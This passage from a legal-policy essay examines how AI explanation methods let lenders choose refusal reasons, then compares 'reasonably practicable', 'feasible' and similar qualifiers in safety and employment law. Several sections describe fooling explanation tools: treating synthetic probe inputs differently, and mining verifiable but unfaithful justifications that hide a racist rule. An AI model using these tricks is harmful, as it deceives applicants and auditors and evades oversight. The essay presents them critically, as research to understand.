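Even when paragraph 2 obliges a supplier to cooperate, paragraph 5 protects its trade secrets and confidential business information, so the supplier can withhold some material. Paragraph 5 does not require the supplier to show the disputed material to a court or authority, although *Dun & Bradstreet* requires this of a firm that withholds an explanation. A bank that received only part of the documentation might have to sue its supplier to find out whether the rest was secret.

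## Why explanation methods let the explainer choose the reason

A bank that wants to tell a refused applicant truthfully what counted against her must still choose which reasons to give. Its model may use twenty inputs in every score, but a readable letter has room for three or four. To pick those, the bank needs a way to measure how much each input mattered. Researchers have devised many such methods, and they can produce different results for the same applicant. A statute that requires only "an explanation" lets the bank use whichever method it likes, and requiring accurate principal reasons narrows the choice less than one might expect.

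A very small model is enough to show why. Suppose the bank measures income and debt in thousands of euros and calculates

score = income − 2 × debt

It approves anyone who scores 24 or more. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so she scores 10.

### Shapley attribution

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known explanation tool built on that rule, treats a model's inputs as the team and its output as the earnings. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the contribution of input *j* as

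φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that expectation when *j* joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that φⱼ is their average over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

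The model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the inputs outside S. One common version takes them from a reference customer, or averages over a dataset of customers. Suppose the reference customer has an income of 50 and a debt of 8, and scores 34. Replacing his income with the applicant's lowers the score from 34 to 14, and then replacing his debt lowers it to 10. Replacing debt first lowers the score to 30, and then replacing income lowers it to 10. In both orders, income contributes −20 and debt −4, which together account for the 24-point gap.

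Now suppose the bank uses a different reference customer, with an income of 32 and a debt of 4.

| Reference customer | Reference score | Income contributes | Debt contributes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 8 | 34 | −20 | −4 | low income |
| Income 32, debt 4 | 24 | −2 | −12 | high debt |

Both accounts are arithmetically exact, but one compares the applicant with a comfortable customer and the other with a customer who only just passed. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as assigning zero to an input that has no effect. But it produces a single answer only after someone has chosen the reference.

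Even a law that looks precise can let the explainer choose the reason. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, praise the American duty to give the "principal reason(s)" for refusing credit as a clear line, because it rules out opaque models whose main factors nobody can isolate. But the model in this example is a formula with only two terms, and its main factor still depends on the comparison.

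### Local surrogates

LIME, a tool published in 2016, builds a *surrogate*, or stand-in, for the model it is used to explain. The surrogate is like the model *h* that Babic and Cohen criticise, but it covers only cases similar to one applicant's. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define the procedure in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results and reports the formula's coefficients as the influence of each input.

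For the two-term model, LIME would give coefficients of 1 for income and −2 for debt. A bank that ranked reasons by coefficient size would always put debt first, but Shapley attribution put income first for one of the two reference customers.

Most opaque models are not linear, so the bank can also affect the explanation by choosing how far LIME alters the applicant's data. Suppose a model ignores differences in income between 28 and 32, but its score rises steeply with income outside that band. If LIME alters the applicant's income of 30 by no more than 2, the explanation will show that income has no influence. If LIME alters it by up to 20, the explanation will show a strong influence. The width of this neighbourhood and the number of altered copies are both settings in the software.

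### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that this kind of account might be adequate. The software searches for a file that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the real one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain that the method is appealing because it takes little computation, works on any model without opening it up, and gives results that lay people understand.

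The applicant needs 14 more points. She would have passed with any of these:

- an income of 44 and the same debt
- a debt of 3 and the same income
- an income of 36 and a debt of 6

Which change is closest depends on how the software measures distance. If it weights €1,000 of income and €1,000 of debt equally, paying off €7,000 is a smaller change than earning €14,000 more, so of the two single changes, the debt option is closer. If it gives debt three times the weight, paying off €7,000 counts as a change of €21,000, and the income option is closer. Someone has to decide how hard it is to pay off a debt compared with getting a raise, because the model doesn't determine that.

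### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They applied six methods to eight models and compared the features that each method ranked highest. Their four datasets included COMPAS, which covers American criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

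The COMPAS data has only seven features, but for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked those features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loan data, which has twenty features. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank and direction of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features.

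The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into such disagreements at work. In a separate study they showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since each measures something slightly different. If specialists have no accepted way of choosing between two explanations, a court will find it hard to rule that the bank chose the wrong one.

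### When the explainer has an interest

An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal may prefer one that the applicant cannot challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) studied how much freedom such a bank has to choose among explanations. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave heavy weight to the first of twelve inputs, while another method ranked the ninth input highest. For a typical opaque model of German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant.

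The bank can also influence its explanations through its choice of model. In a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give different reasons for a patient even when the models agreed. On the German loans, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. Each of these choices is defensible on its own, so an outsider would struggle to show that the bank had made any of them to hide something. A plausible explanation doesn't prove much either. For tumour data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

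A dishonest bank could even build a model that misleads the explanation tool. LIME, for example, tests a model on altered files, many of which don't resemble any real customer's. The bank could apply one rule to realistic files and a harmless rule to artificial ones, and the tool would report the harmless one. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, describe earlier work that used this weakness to make racist decisions appear to rest on innocuous features. An inspector who read the code might catch this.

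Zhou and Joachims found that a dishonest explainer may be able to use verifiable facts instead of tricks. They took 6,172 COMPAS cases, set aside 1,235 for testing, and used the rest as a public record of who had reoffended. Their software searched this record for facts such as "people with this charge and this many past convictions reoffend significantly less often than others". Each statement used at most two features, never race, sex or age, and anyone with the record could verify it.

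The researchers then tried to defend the decisions of four systems, including one that sorted defendants by race. The software found an innocent supporting statement for 88% of the racist system's decisions, compared with 91% for the real COMPAS predictions and 83% for random ones. In 68% of cases, it could have found a statement to support either decision. It tried every combination of features and kept whatever was statistically significant, so some of the patterns it found were probably coincidences.

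These statements described past defendants, not the system that made the decision. A lender that used them would breach a duty to give the factors it actually considered, but a person with only one letter could not detect the breach. Zhou and Joachims found contradictions when they pooled many statements. However, honest explanations also contradict one another because they simplify, and they found no threshold that separated honest explanations from dishonest ones.

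Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

### Attempts to rank the methods

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. An applicant should be cautious about relying on such agreement, since it is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model if the bank trained the model to produce it.

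Another approach is to find out which methods best fit the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then weighted the properties by what each article of the AI Act seems to require, to give each method a compliance score for each article. Some of the property scores are below. DiCE is a tool that generates counterfactuals.

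| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that mattered | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Misses no feature that mattered | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar people similar explanations | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high compliance score does not prove compliance. SHAP's score of 4 for resistance to manipulation looks too high, since Popoola and Sheppard cite work in which researchers deliberately manipulated its explanations.

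A ranking like this could help a regulator discourage LIME, whose random sampling can give the same applicant different reasons on different runs. But both accounts in the two-term model came from exact SHAP calculations, so a bank that used the top-ranked method could still choose whether to give income or debt as the reason.

### Explanations written by a language model

A bank could also ask a language model to write the refusal letter. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether such explanations treat people equally. It gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in a name or similar detail signalling the person's demographic group. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

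The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, and by 13.5 words in the median pair. They also differed in tone, reading level and how firmly they stated their conclusions. All eight of Veldanda's measures showed statistically significant differences, but the test was only whether the absolute difference was greater than zero. Almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the answer, so two names from the same group might have produced a similar result. The gap between models is more informative. The differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B, so a bank's choice of model affects how evenly it treats people. Instructions to be fair, or to ignore personal characteristics, had no significant effect on style.

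A more basic problem is that the models in the study explained decisions they had not made. For one of the measures, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts, and got an answer in all but four cases, which failed for technical reasons. A bank that gives a language model the file and the outcome will get a fluent letter whichever way the bank decided. The letter is a guess about what drove the score unless the bank also supplies those factors.

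### What an explanation can prove

Even if the bank chooses its method honestly, the applicant may be unable to use the explanation to show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues proved this for LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that nearly always produces the same decision. Legal scholars had suggested that people could contest a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. For instance, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, something seems to be wrong with the model.

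The researchers agree that something is wrong, but the error may be in the estimate for a similar application rather than in the applicant's own. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. It estimates her risk at 14%, or 9% if she asks for a larger loan. If a larger loan makes default more likely, at least one of these estimates is wrong. But her true risk might be 14%, and 16% with the larger loan, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

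Counterfactuals have the same limit. A woman who learns that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan can reasonably say that the bank should treat them alike, but that does not establish which decision was the mistake. Even this much depends on common sense being right. If it is wrong, a conflict with it proves nothing, and sharp differences in treatment can be justified, as when a lender refuses someone of 17 and accepts someone of 18.

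Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give a bank reason to reverse its decision. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. Counterfactuals are bad at revealing such errors, as Huang and Grote also point out. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's debt as 10 when it was 3. With the correct figure, she would have scored 24 and passed. The bank tells her that she would have needed an income of 44, which is true of the model but gives her no reason to check the debt. Both papers therefore recommend letting people query the model a limited number of times with their own figures. The applicant could then enter her real debt and see the decision change.

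Another kind is conflict between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, so the bank could have ended up with many different models of about the same accuracy. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. The bank has no good reason to think its own model is more likely to be right than the others. If 99 of the 100 refuse her, this argument barely helps her, because the minimum chance of error is then only 1%.

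The last kind is relevant information that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job. The bank has no formula for weighing it, so the applicant would have to persuade a person.

Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the GDPR as arguably already giving people access to all three, but this is their reading, not a court's. They acknowledge that training many models is expensive and that queries could expose a firm's secrets. They also assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who would repay, and they leave open what should happen when the bank's interests conflict with the applicant's.

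### Narrowing the choice

A legislature could take the choice of reference away from the bank. American law does this in part. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select its reasons. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or those on which she scored furthest below applicants who only just passed. These comparisons are much like the two reference customers above, and they can produce different reasons. The letter can mention both factors if there are only two, but if there are twenty, the choice of comparison determines which ones she is told about.

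A statute could require the bank to use just one of these comparisons. Comparing an applicant with people who only just passed is better if she plans to apply again, because the differences show what separated her from approval. Comparing her with the average applicant may be more useful if she suspects that the bank treats people like her unusually. Requiring one comparison will therefore serve one purpose of the duty better than others, but it stops the bank from choosing a convenient comparison for each letter.

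Fidelity tests check whether an explanation matches the model. To test a surrogate, an examiner can generate new altered files and measure the average squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. If a letter gives debt as the reason, she can lower the debt in the file and see whether the score rises. Such tests would expose a lender that made up its reasons or used a badly fitting surrogate. They would not help her choose between low income and high debt in the two-term model, because both explanations match the model exactly. Popoola and Sheppard add that no post-hoc method can certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. Whether it does depends on what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group, which cannot be determined from past data without assumptions about cause and effect.

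An interpretable model serves as its own explanation. Babic and Cohen, who call explainable AI "fool's gold", would rather use such models and openly accept any loss of accuracy. If the bank printed the two-term formula in its letter, the applicant could compare herself with anyone she liked, and the bank's choice of reference would no longer matter. If the formula had 200 terms, someone would again have to select a few. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that tested this with an explainer who had something to hide.

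A recent version of this reply uses formal logic. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Logic-solving software derives the answer from the trial's criteria and the patient's case, and lists the assumptions it made and the conditions that would reverse the result. The stated reasons are the derivation itself, so nobody needs to reconstruct them afterwards. This approach suits decisions that follow written criteria, as many decisions about benefits do. But lenders use statistical models because no known set of rules determines who will repay.

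### Justification in place of explanation

The applicant may not need to know how the model works. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which firms formally comply with a transparency duty that achieves nothing. He reports studies in which lawyers could not make sense of the output of explanation tools because it looked nothing like the arguments and evidence they were used to. A borrower is unlikely to understand a list of Shapley values any better.

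Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to justify her ruling with the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. She doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain, and she can't simply write that an expert witness said so. A bank that refuses credit should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual terms that support the refusal, rather than rely on "the score was too low". Górski thinks the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive supports this reading, since it gives borrowers an explanation of both the logic of the automated processing and what it meant for the decision.

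A justification may be even easier to choose than an explanation. Zhou and Joachims could justify either decision in 68% of their cases, and the racist system could have output those justifications instead of the true reasons. A judge's reasons matter because an appeal court can overturn a bad argument and later litigants can cite a good one. Neither check applies to a bank's letter unless the law provides for it.

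The law could hold the bank to its reasons. A bank that wrote "your debt is more than a quarter of your income" would then have to refuse everyone else of whom that is true, or explain the difference. The applicant could check the reason against her own records, and a regulator could check it against other applicants' files without examining the model. A bank that picked a convenient reason for one applicant would have to apply it to thousands of others. The rule would make it harder to refuse people because of subtle statistical patterns, because the bank would have to publish those patterns as rules or lend to people it predicts will default.

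## What other regulation has learned from "reasonable" and "feasible"

A legislature that doesn't want to ban useful models can require an explanation only where it is "reasonable" or "feasible" to give one. Courts have had little chance to interpret these qualifiers in AI law, but they have interpreted them for decades in laws on workplace safety, pollution and employment. Several of the duties in those laws stayed demanding, but American employers' duty to accommodate their workers' religious practices required very little of many employers for 46 years, until the Supreme Court corrected lower courts' reading of it.

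### Gross disproportion

In the 1940s, part of the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a British miner named Edwards. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The National Coal Board, which ran the state-owned mines, argued that supporting all its roads would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against the Board in 1949 and explained what an owner would have to prove to be excused.

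The charity CASCAIDr summarises the ruling in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that could be done. The owner must put the risk on one side of a scale and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The excuse holds only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk:

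cost > d × benefit, with d above 1

The benefit is the value of the harm the measure would prevent, and d is the multiple of that benefit the cost must exceed before the disproportion counts as gross. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft that circulated among pipeline operators, gives the same test and calls d the "disproportion factor".

No court has fixed the value of d, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for it. HSE publishes the rules of thumb its nuclear inspectors start from, which use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

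Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would remove a 1% chance that the machine kills somebody during its working life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £20,000, so the guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With d at 3, the employer would have to fit it even if it cost £60,000.

An employer who wants to avoid the expense will therefore dispute the benefit. If a consultant puts the chance of a death at 0.4%, the benefit falls to £8,000 and the threshold to £24,000, and the employer is excused. HSE tells employers to vary their assumptions and check whether the answer changes. It also discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, but costs at the Treasury's usual 3.5%. At the lower rate, a benefit of £100,000 in twenty years counts as about £74,000 today instead of £50,000.

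Most employers never do this arithmetic. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with "good practice", meaning those that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. An employer who wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis undermine established good practice, and the nuclear regulator ONR will not consider arguments that such practice is too expensive. So arguments about cost mainly concern extra precautions, or new technologies for which no good practice exists yet.

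This makes it important to keep good practice up to date. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) gives several reasons for revising it, including better technology, cheaper controls and new knowledge about a hazard. But a precaution that a few ambitious firms have taken does not bind the others unless HSE recognises it, and the owner of an old plant may not have to bring it fully up to modern standards.

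An out-of-date code can also protect the employers who follow it. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers who had lost hearing before 1990. A 1972 government code set the limit at 90 decibels, and many of the workers had spent years in noise slightly below that. The judges held, by three to two, that an ordinary employer who relied on the code was not liable for that period, although firms that had known more about the danger could be liable.

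### Who proves the excuse

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (1974) extended the qualifier to almost all work. Section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords held that the prosecution need only prove that the work exposed someone to a risk, and does not have to identify what the employer should have done differently.

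This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose jurors think there is a 30% chance that a firm could not reasonably have done more. Under section 40 they must convict, because the firm has to persuade them that this is more likely than not. If the prosecution had to prove that the firm could reasonably have done more, the jurors would have to acquit, since a 30% chance that it could not leaves reasonable doubt.

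Defendants have objected that this allows a court to convict people who may be innocent. A recent example is the Court of Appeal case *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021). A nursing-home resident had died of burns from scalding bath water, and prosecutors charged the company and a director. Their lawyers argued that a defendant should only have to produce enough evidence to raise the excuse, and that the prosecution should then have to disprove it. They pointed out that HSE has strong investigative powers, that both sides usually call experts, and that the prosecution has to prove its whole case against dangerous drivers.

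The court refused, mainly because the House of Lords had already approved a 2002 decision on the same point. In that case, a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor, and the judges gave practical reasons for putting the burden of proof on his employer. The people who run a business know what precautions they considered and why they rejected them. In a complicated case, the defendant may have the only relevant expertise. If the prosecution had to prove the point, the trial would be about the regulator's proposals rather than what the employer had done.

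These reasons are persuasive for a company facing a fine but weaker for a director. One of the reasons the judges gave in 2002 was that the defendant could not go to prison, and since Parliament raised the penalties in 2008, a director has faced up to two years in prison.

The rule also affects employers who never go to court. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1975), the minister Harold Walker refused to amend section 40 because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. An employer who expects to have to prove this has reason to make the comparison before an accident and keep a record of it.

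### The challenge in Luxembourg

The European Commission thought that the British qualifier "reasonably practicable" broke EU law. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble stated that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The negotiators had also rejected a British and Irish request to include the qualifier in the directive. The United Kingdom replied that its courts applied the test objectively and ignored the employer's financial position.

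The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) in the European Court of Justice. It argued mainly that employers must be liable for every accident, even without fault, and the judges found no such rule in the directive. It also conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, but never explained clearly what the directive did require, so the judges could not tell whether the British wording required less.

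*ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (ETUI-REHS, 2007) reports the European Trade Union Confederation's fears about the ruling, which it interprets as accepting that financial considerations can limit the duty. That goes a little too far, because the Court held only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, also recommended dismissing the action, but *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) reports that he thought a defence based on anything more than technical infeasibility was incompatible with the directive. The judgment is therefore weak evidence that cost is a legitimate excuse, and better evidence that a qualifier is hard to attack when nobody has specified what the full duty would demand.

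### What the death figures can prove

Far fewer people now die in accidents at work in Britain. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* reports that 126 workers were killed in the year to March 2026, compared with 217 twenty years earlier and 495 in 1981. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, put the figure at more than 650 a year when the 1974 Act became law. They attribute much of the fall to the Act, but accept that other trends may have contributed.

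One of those trends is the decline of dangerous industries. *UK key workplace safety statistics released by HSE*, from myosh, quotes HSE as attributing part of the fall to the shift from mining and manufacturing to services. Figures that HSE (2026) published with its latest count show 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing, against 0.37 across all industries. At those rates, moving just 1% of the workforce from jobs of average risk into farming would raise the national rate by about 0.08, or a fifth.

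The count also leaves out deaths on the roads and deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work still causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. Much of that exposure happened long ago, so these deaths are weak evidence of how well the law works now. But HSE's *Historical picture* describes the broader trend in work-related illness as mixed, while injuries have fallen greatly. An inspector can investigate a fall from a roof the same week, but when a disease takes thirty years to develop, there may be nobody who can reconstruct what the employer could have done.

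Even if the Act caused most of the improvement, no one can separate the effect of "reasonably practicable" from the effects of the Act's other changes. The Act also set up HSE, gave inspectors new powers and extended protection to millions of workers whom earlier laws had missed. But the figures do rule out the strongest criticism of the qualifier, that a duty limited by cost is bound to achieve nothing.

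### "Capable of being done"

The United States chose a different qualifier. Its Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to limit toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers material harm to health. Congress added those words after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original text could close every business in the country. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the limits on the Secretary's behalf.

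In 1978, OSHA restricted cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the most disabling form. OSHA set the limit for yarn-making at 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air and estimated the cost to the whole industry at $656.5 million. The industry preferred a limit of 500, at which a quarter of yarn workers would have developed at least a mild form of the disease, compared with about 13% at 200. A union had asked for 100, but OSHA concluded that the industry did not have the technology to meet that limit.

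The textile companies sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The majority relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". In its view, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable. OSHA could not reweigh them and reach a different answer.

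"Feasible" had a much weaker meaning elsewhere in American safety law. In 1976 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, decided that noise controls were "feasible" only if their benefits justified their costs. It abandoned that test after the Supreme Court's decision, in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) and *The Dolese Company* (1982). But the noise rule came from an older law, not the provision the Supreme Court had interpreted, and in 1984 the commission went back to weighing costs and benefits.

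Ear protectors cost much less than quieter machinery, so employers could usually argue that the machinery was not worth buying. OSHA's inspectors came to accept ear protectors in most workplaces with noise of up to 100 decibels, although the legal limit for a full working day is 90. In 2010, OSHA proposed to read "feasible" in the noise rule as "capable of being done". It withdrew the proposal a few months later, after businesses objected.

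The lead industry tested how broadly "capable of being done" could be read. In 1978, OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, a level few plants could meet. In 1980, a federal appeals court in Washington decided that OSHA was not restricted to what existing technology could achieve. It could choose a limit that only the most advanced plants had reached, and only in some of their operations, if the evidence made it reasonably likely that a typical firm could develop and install the technology to meet it. Lawyers call this a *technology-forcing* standard. The limit was economically feasible, even if some firms would close, unless it threatened the industry as a whole.

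OSHA still had to provide the evidence. The court upheld the limit for several industries, including lead smelting and battery-making, but told OSHA to reconsider it for many others where it had not shown that firms could comply. OSHA had also allowed time for the technology to become available, giving primary smelters ten years. Once a court has upheld a limit, the burden of proof moves to the employer, who must show that engineering controls cannot work in a particular plant. An employer who succeeds must still install whatever controls are feasible and give workers respirators for the remaining exposure.

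There is some evidence that technology-forcing rules work. A 1995 study for Congress found that textile firms had met the cotton dust limit for much less than OSHA predicted, partly because they bought modern machines that were also more productive. But the study examined only a few rules, and firms that were about to modernise anyway would have found compliance cheap.

The weakness of the American system is that only a new rule can change a limit, so a law can force firms to improve their technology once and then let them stay where they are for half a century. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The federal limit for lead was still 50 micrograms in 2025, when California's limit fell to 10.

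### Best available techniques

European pollution law tries to solve this problem by publishing what is feasible and revising it regularly. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers tens of thousands of large installations, such as power stations, steelworks and chemical plants. Their permits must be based on the "best available techniques". A technique is available if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. It doesn't have to be in use in the operator's own country, so a steelmaker can't claim that a filter is unavailable just because no domestic competitor uses it.

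The EU, not the operator, decides which techniques count as available. A European Commission office in Seville collects emissions data from real plants, discusses them with national officials, companies and environmental groups, and produces a reference document for each industry, often several hundred pages long. After national governments have voted on the main conclusions, the Commission adopts them as binding law. The conclusions include the ranges of emissions that plants achieve with the best techniques. For large existing hard-coal power stations, the range for nitrogen oxides was 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre as a yearly average. Authorities have four years from the publication of the conclusions to update permits and make sure that plants comply.

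Companies have an interest in what these documents say. They hold most of the data and employ many of the experts, and Greenpeace reported in 2015 that just over half the members of the group revising the power-station document worked for industry. Regulators need to learn from industry what the equipment can do, but an expert whose employer would have to buy it has a reason to give cautious estimates. The group's membership doesn't prove that the ranges were too lenient.

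The ranges also gave firms an easier way to save money than seeking an exemption. A coal plant emitting 150 milligrams complied as fully as one emitting 65, and authorities mostly set permits at the lenient end. In 2024, the EU amended the directive to require the strictest limit each installation can achieve, and gave member states until July 2026 to change their laws.

An operator that cannot stay within the range can ask for a *derogation*, a permit with a weaker limit. The authority must find that the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics make the cost disproportionately high compared with the environmental benefit. Being short of money is not an accepted reason. If a filter would cost €40 million and bring €10 million of benefits at every plant of the same kind, no single operator can use that comparison to get a derogation. The place to raise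 that objection is Seville, where the whole industry's costs are considered.

The authority must also publish the derogation and the reasons for it, which lets outsiders challenge it. Bulgarian authorities let Maritsa East 2, a large lignite power station, exceed the range for sulphur dioxide, and an environmental association took them to court. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an authority must consider the surrounding air quality and refuse a derogation that would help push pollution above the legal limits there. Under the 2024 amendment, authorities must reassess each derogation at least every four years.

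However, reference documents take years to write. The Commission aims to revise each one every eight years, but the conclusions for iron and steel date from 2012. The documents also don't make the test easy to apply. British nuclear sites have to satisfy both "reasonably practicable" and "best available techniques". The regulators and companies involved have decades of experience with both tests, but *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, from the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to the sites' projects.

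### Undue hardship

Since 1972, American civil-rights law has required employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless they show that this would cause "undue hardship" to the business. Larry Hardison, a clerk for Trans World Airlines at an aircraft maintenance base in Kansas City, belonged to a church that forbade work on Saturdays. The airline fired him when he stopped coming in on Saturdays.

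The Supreme Court sided with the airline in 1977. Most of the judgment was about seniority, since giving Hardison his Saturdays off could have meant taking them from colleagues whose contract let them choose their shifts first. But the Court also wrote, in one sentence, that an employer need not bear "more than a de minimis cost", meaning a trivial one. Justice Marshall pointed out in dissent that paying someone overtime to replace Hardison would have cost the airline only $150 in total, because he could have moved back to his old shift after three months.

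Lower courts turned the sentence about trivial costs into the general test. Nearly every accommodation costs something, if only a supervisor's time, so an employer with a competent lawyer could usually find a cost that was more than trivial. The statute still contained the duty and the words "undue hardship", and nobody had added an exemption.

Congress used the same two words, "undue hardship", in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, but defined them. An employer must accommodate a disabled worker unless this would require "significant difficulty or expense", judged by factors such as the cost and the employer's resources. Congressional committees said they did not want courts to apply the 1977 test. For the next 33 years, a company might have to spend thousands of dollars on equipment for a disabled employee, yet be allowed to refuse to spend a few hundred so that another employee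 could observe the Sabbath.

The Supreme Court corrected the religious test in *Groff v. DeJoy* in 2023. Gerald Groff, a postal worker in Pennsylvania, had refused for religious reasons to deliver parcels on Sundays and resigned after repeated discipline. The justices unanimously held that an employer must show a burden that is substantial in the overall context of its business. They described this as the right reading of the 1977 case, whose majority opinion also referred several times to "substantial" costs.

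*Groff* also limits what counts as a burden. Colleagues' dislike of a religion, or of accommodating it, does not count, and their extra work counts only if it affects the running of the business. An employer that rejects one accommodation, such as making others work overtime, must also consider alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps. The Court did not adopt the disability test or decide whether Groff should win, so lower courts still have to work out how large a burden is substantial.

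### What kept a duty demanding

These qualifiers differ in who must prove the excuse, what standard it is judged against, who keeps that standard up to date, and whether outsiders can see when someone relies on the excuse.

| Qualifier | Who proves the excuse | Measured against | Who updates it | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "reasonably practicable" | the employer | d × the benefit | HSE, through good practice | rarely, before an inspection or accident |
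| US, "feasible" limits on toxic substances | OSHA for the industry, then the employer for its plant | what the industry can do and survive | OSHA, by a new rule | the limit is, but a plant's excuse usually is not |
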